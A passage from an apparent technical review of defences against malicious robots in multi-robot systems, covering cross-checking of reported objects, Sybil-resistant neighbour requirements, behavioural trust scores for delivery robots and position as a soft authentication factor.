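| Many attackers | 62.1% | 89.1% | 85.9% | 93.3% |
| Warehouse, two attackers among five robots | 60.0% | 92.5% | 92.0% | 97.3% |

Cautious attackers add false objects mainly when neighbours already support them, and hide real ones mainly when nobody else has reported them. The system identified few of these attackers, and about four in five stayed trusted, judging by the figures. It still filtered out most of their false objects. Without any checks, 88.3% of the objects would have been real. The warehouse result is encouraging because the network was trained only on a much simpler simulation, but the method needs robots with overlapping views.

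Cross-checking also needs reliable identities. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (Mitra, Ghawash and colleagues, 2020) studies devices that estimate a changing quantity from each other's reports. A device that may have f malicious neighbours needs at least 2f + 1 neighbours to supply the information. It therefore needs three if a single attacker uses one name, and 15 if that attacker uses seven. A channel test that exposes the invented names would lower the requirement again. The device can instead rely on one neighbour that attackers cannot compromise, or on three neighbours of different types if attackers can break into only one type.

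Robots can also judge each other by what they do. In the delivery system with the 67-score average, a server assigns requests according to reported positions, and attackers report false positions to attract requests that they then ignore. The server rewards a robot for each pickup. It penalises the last robot assigned to a request that expires, and any robot that should have reached the customer in time but did not. A robot's behavioural trust is

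(1 + 0.25 × rewards) / (2 + 0.25 × (rewards + penalties))

and the server can remove the robot once this falls to 0.1, which takes 32 penalties if the robot has no rewards.

The location scores come from GPS signal quality. They become less useful when attackers report positions close to their true ones, but any requests the attackers ignore still count against them. In simulations based on San Francisco taxi demand, combining both kinds of evidence left fewer attackers in the fleet than using either alone. The simulated server compared reported positions with the true ones. A real server would need an independent position reference, and the direction of a robot's radio signal might provide part of it.

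Behaviour checks are also vulnerable to attackers that misbehave only sometimes. Under the formula above, an attacker that earns one reward for every nine penalties keeps its score just above 0.1 indefinitely. The researchers did not test attackers that complete some requests. They also acknowledge that congestion or a hardware fault can look like misconduct.

### Combining channel scores with keys

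Signatures, channel scores and behaviour checks expose different attacks:

| Attack | Signature | Channel score | Cross-checks and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names without valid keys | detects | can detect | may be misled by false witnesses |
| Stolen key used from another place | misses | can detect | can detect if the thief sends false data |
| Hijacked robot that reports false objects from its true position | misses | misses | can detect |

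Gil and colleagues point to protocols that use position as a second, "soft" authentication factor alongside a conventional one. It makes sense to keep position soft, because most alarms can be false when forgeries are rare. If signatures stop most forgeries, so that only one in 10,000 messages with a valid signature comes from a thief, then only about one channel alarm in 300 would be correct at the error rates used above. The receiver should therefore respond to an alarm by measuring the sender again once the channel has changed, rather than rejecting the message outright.
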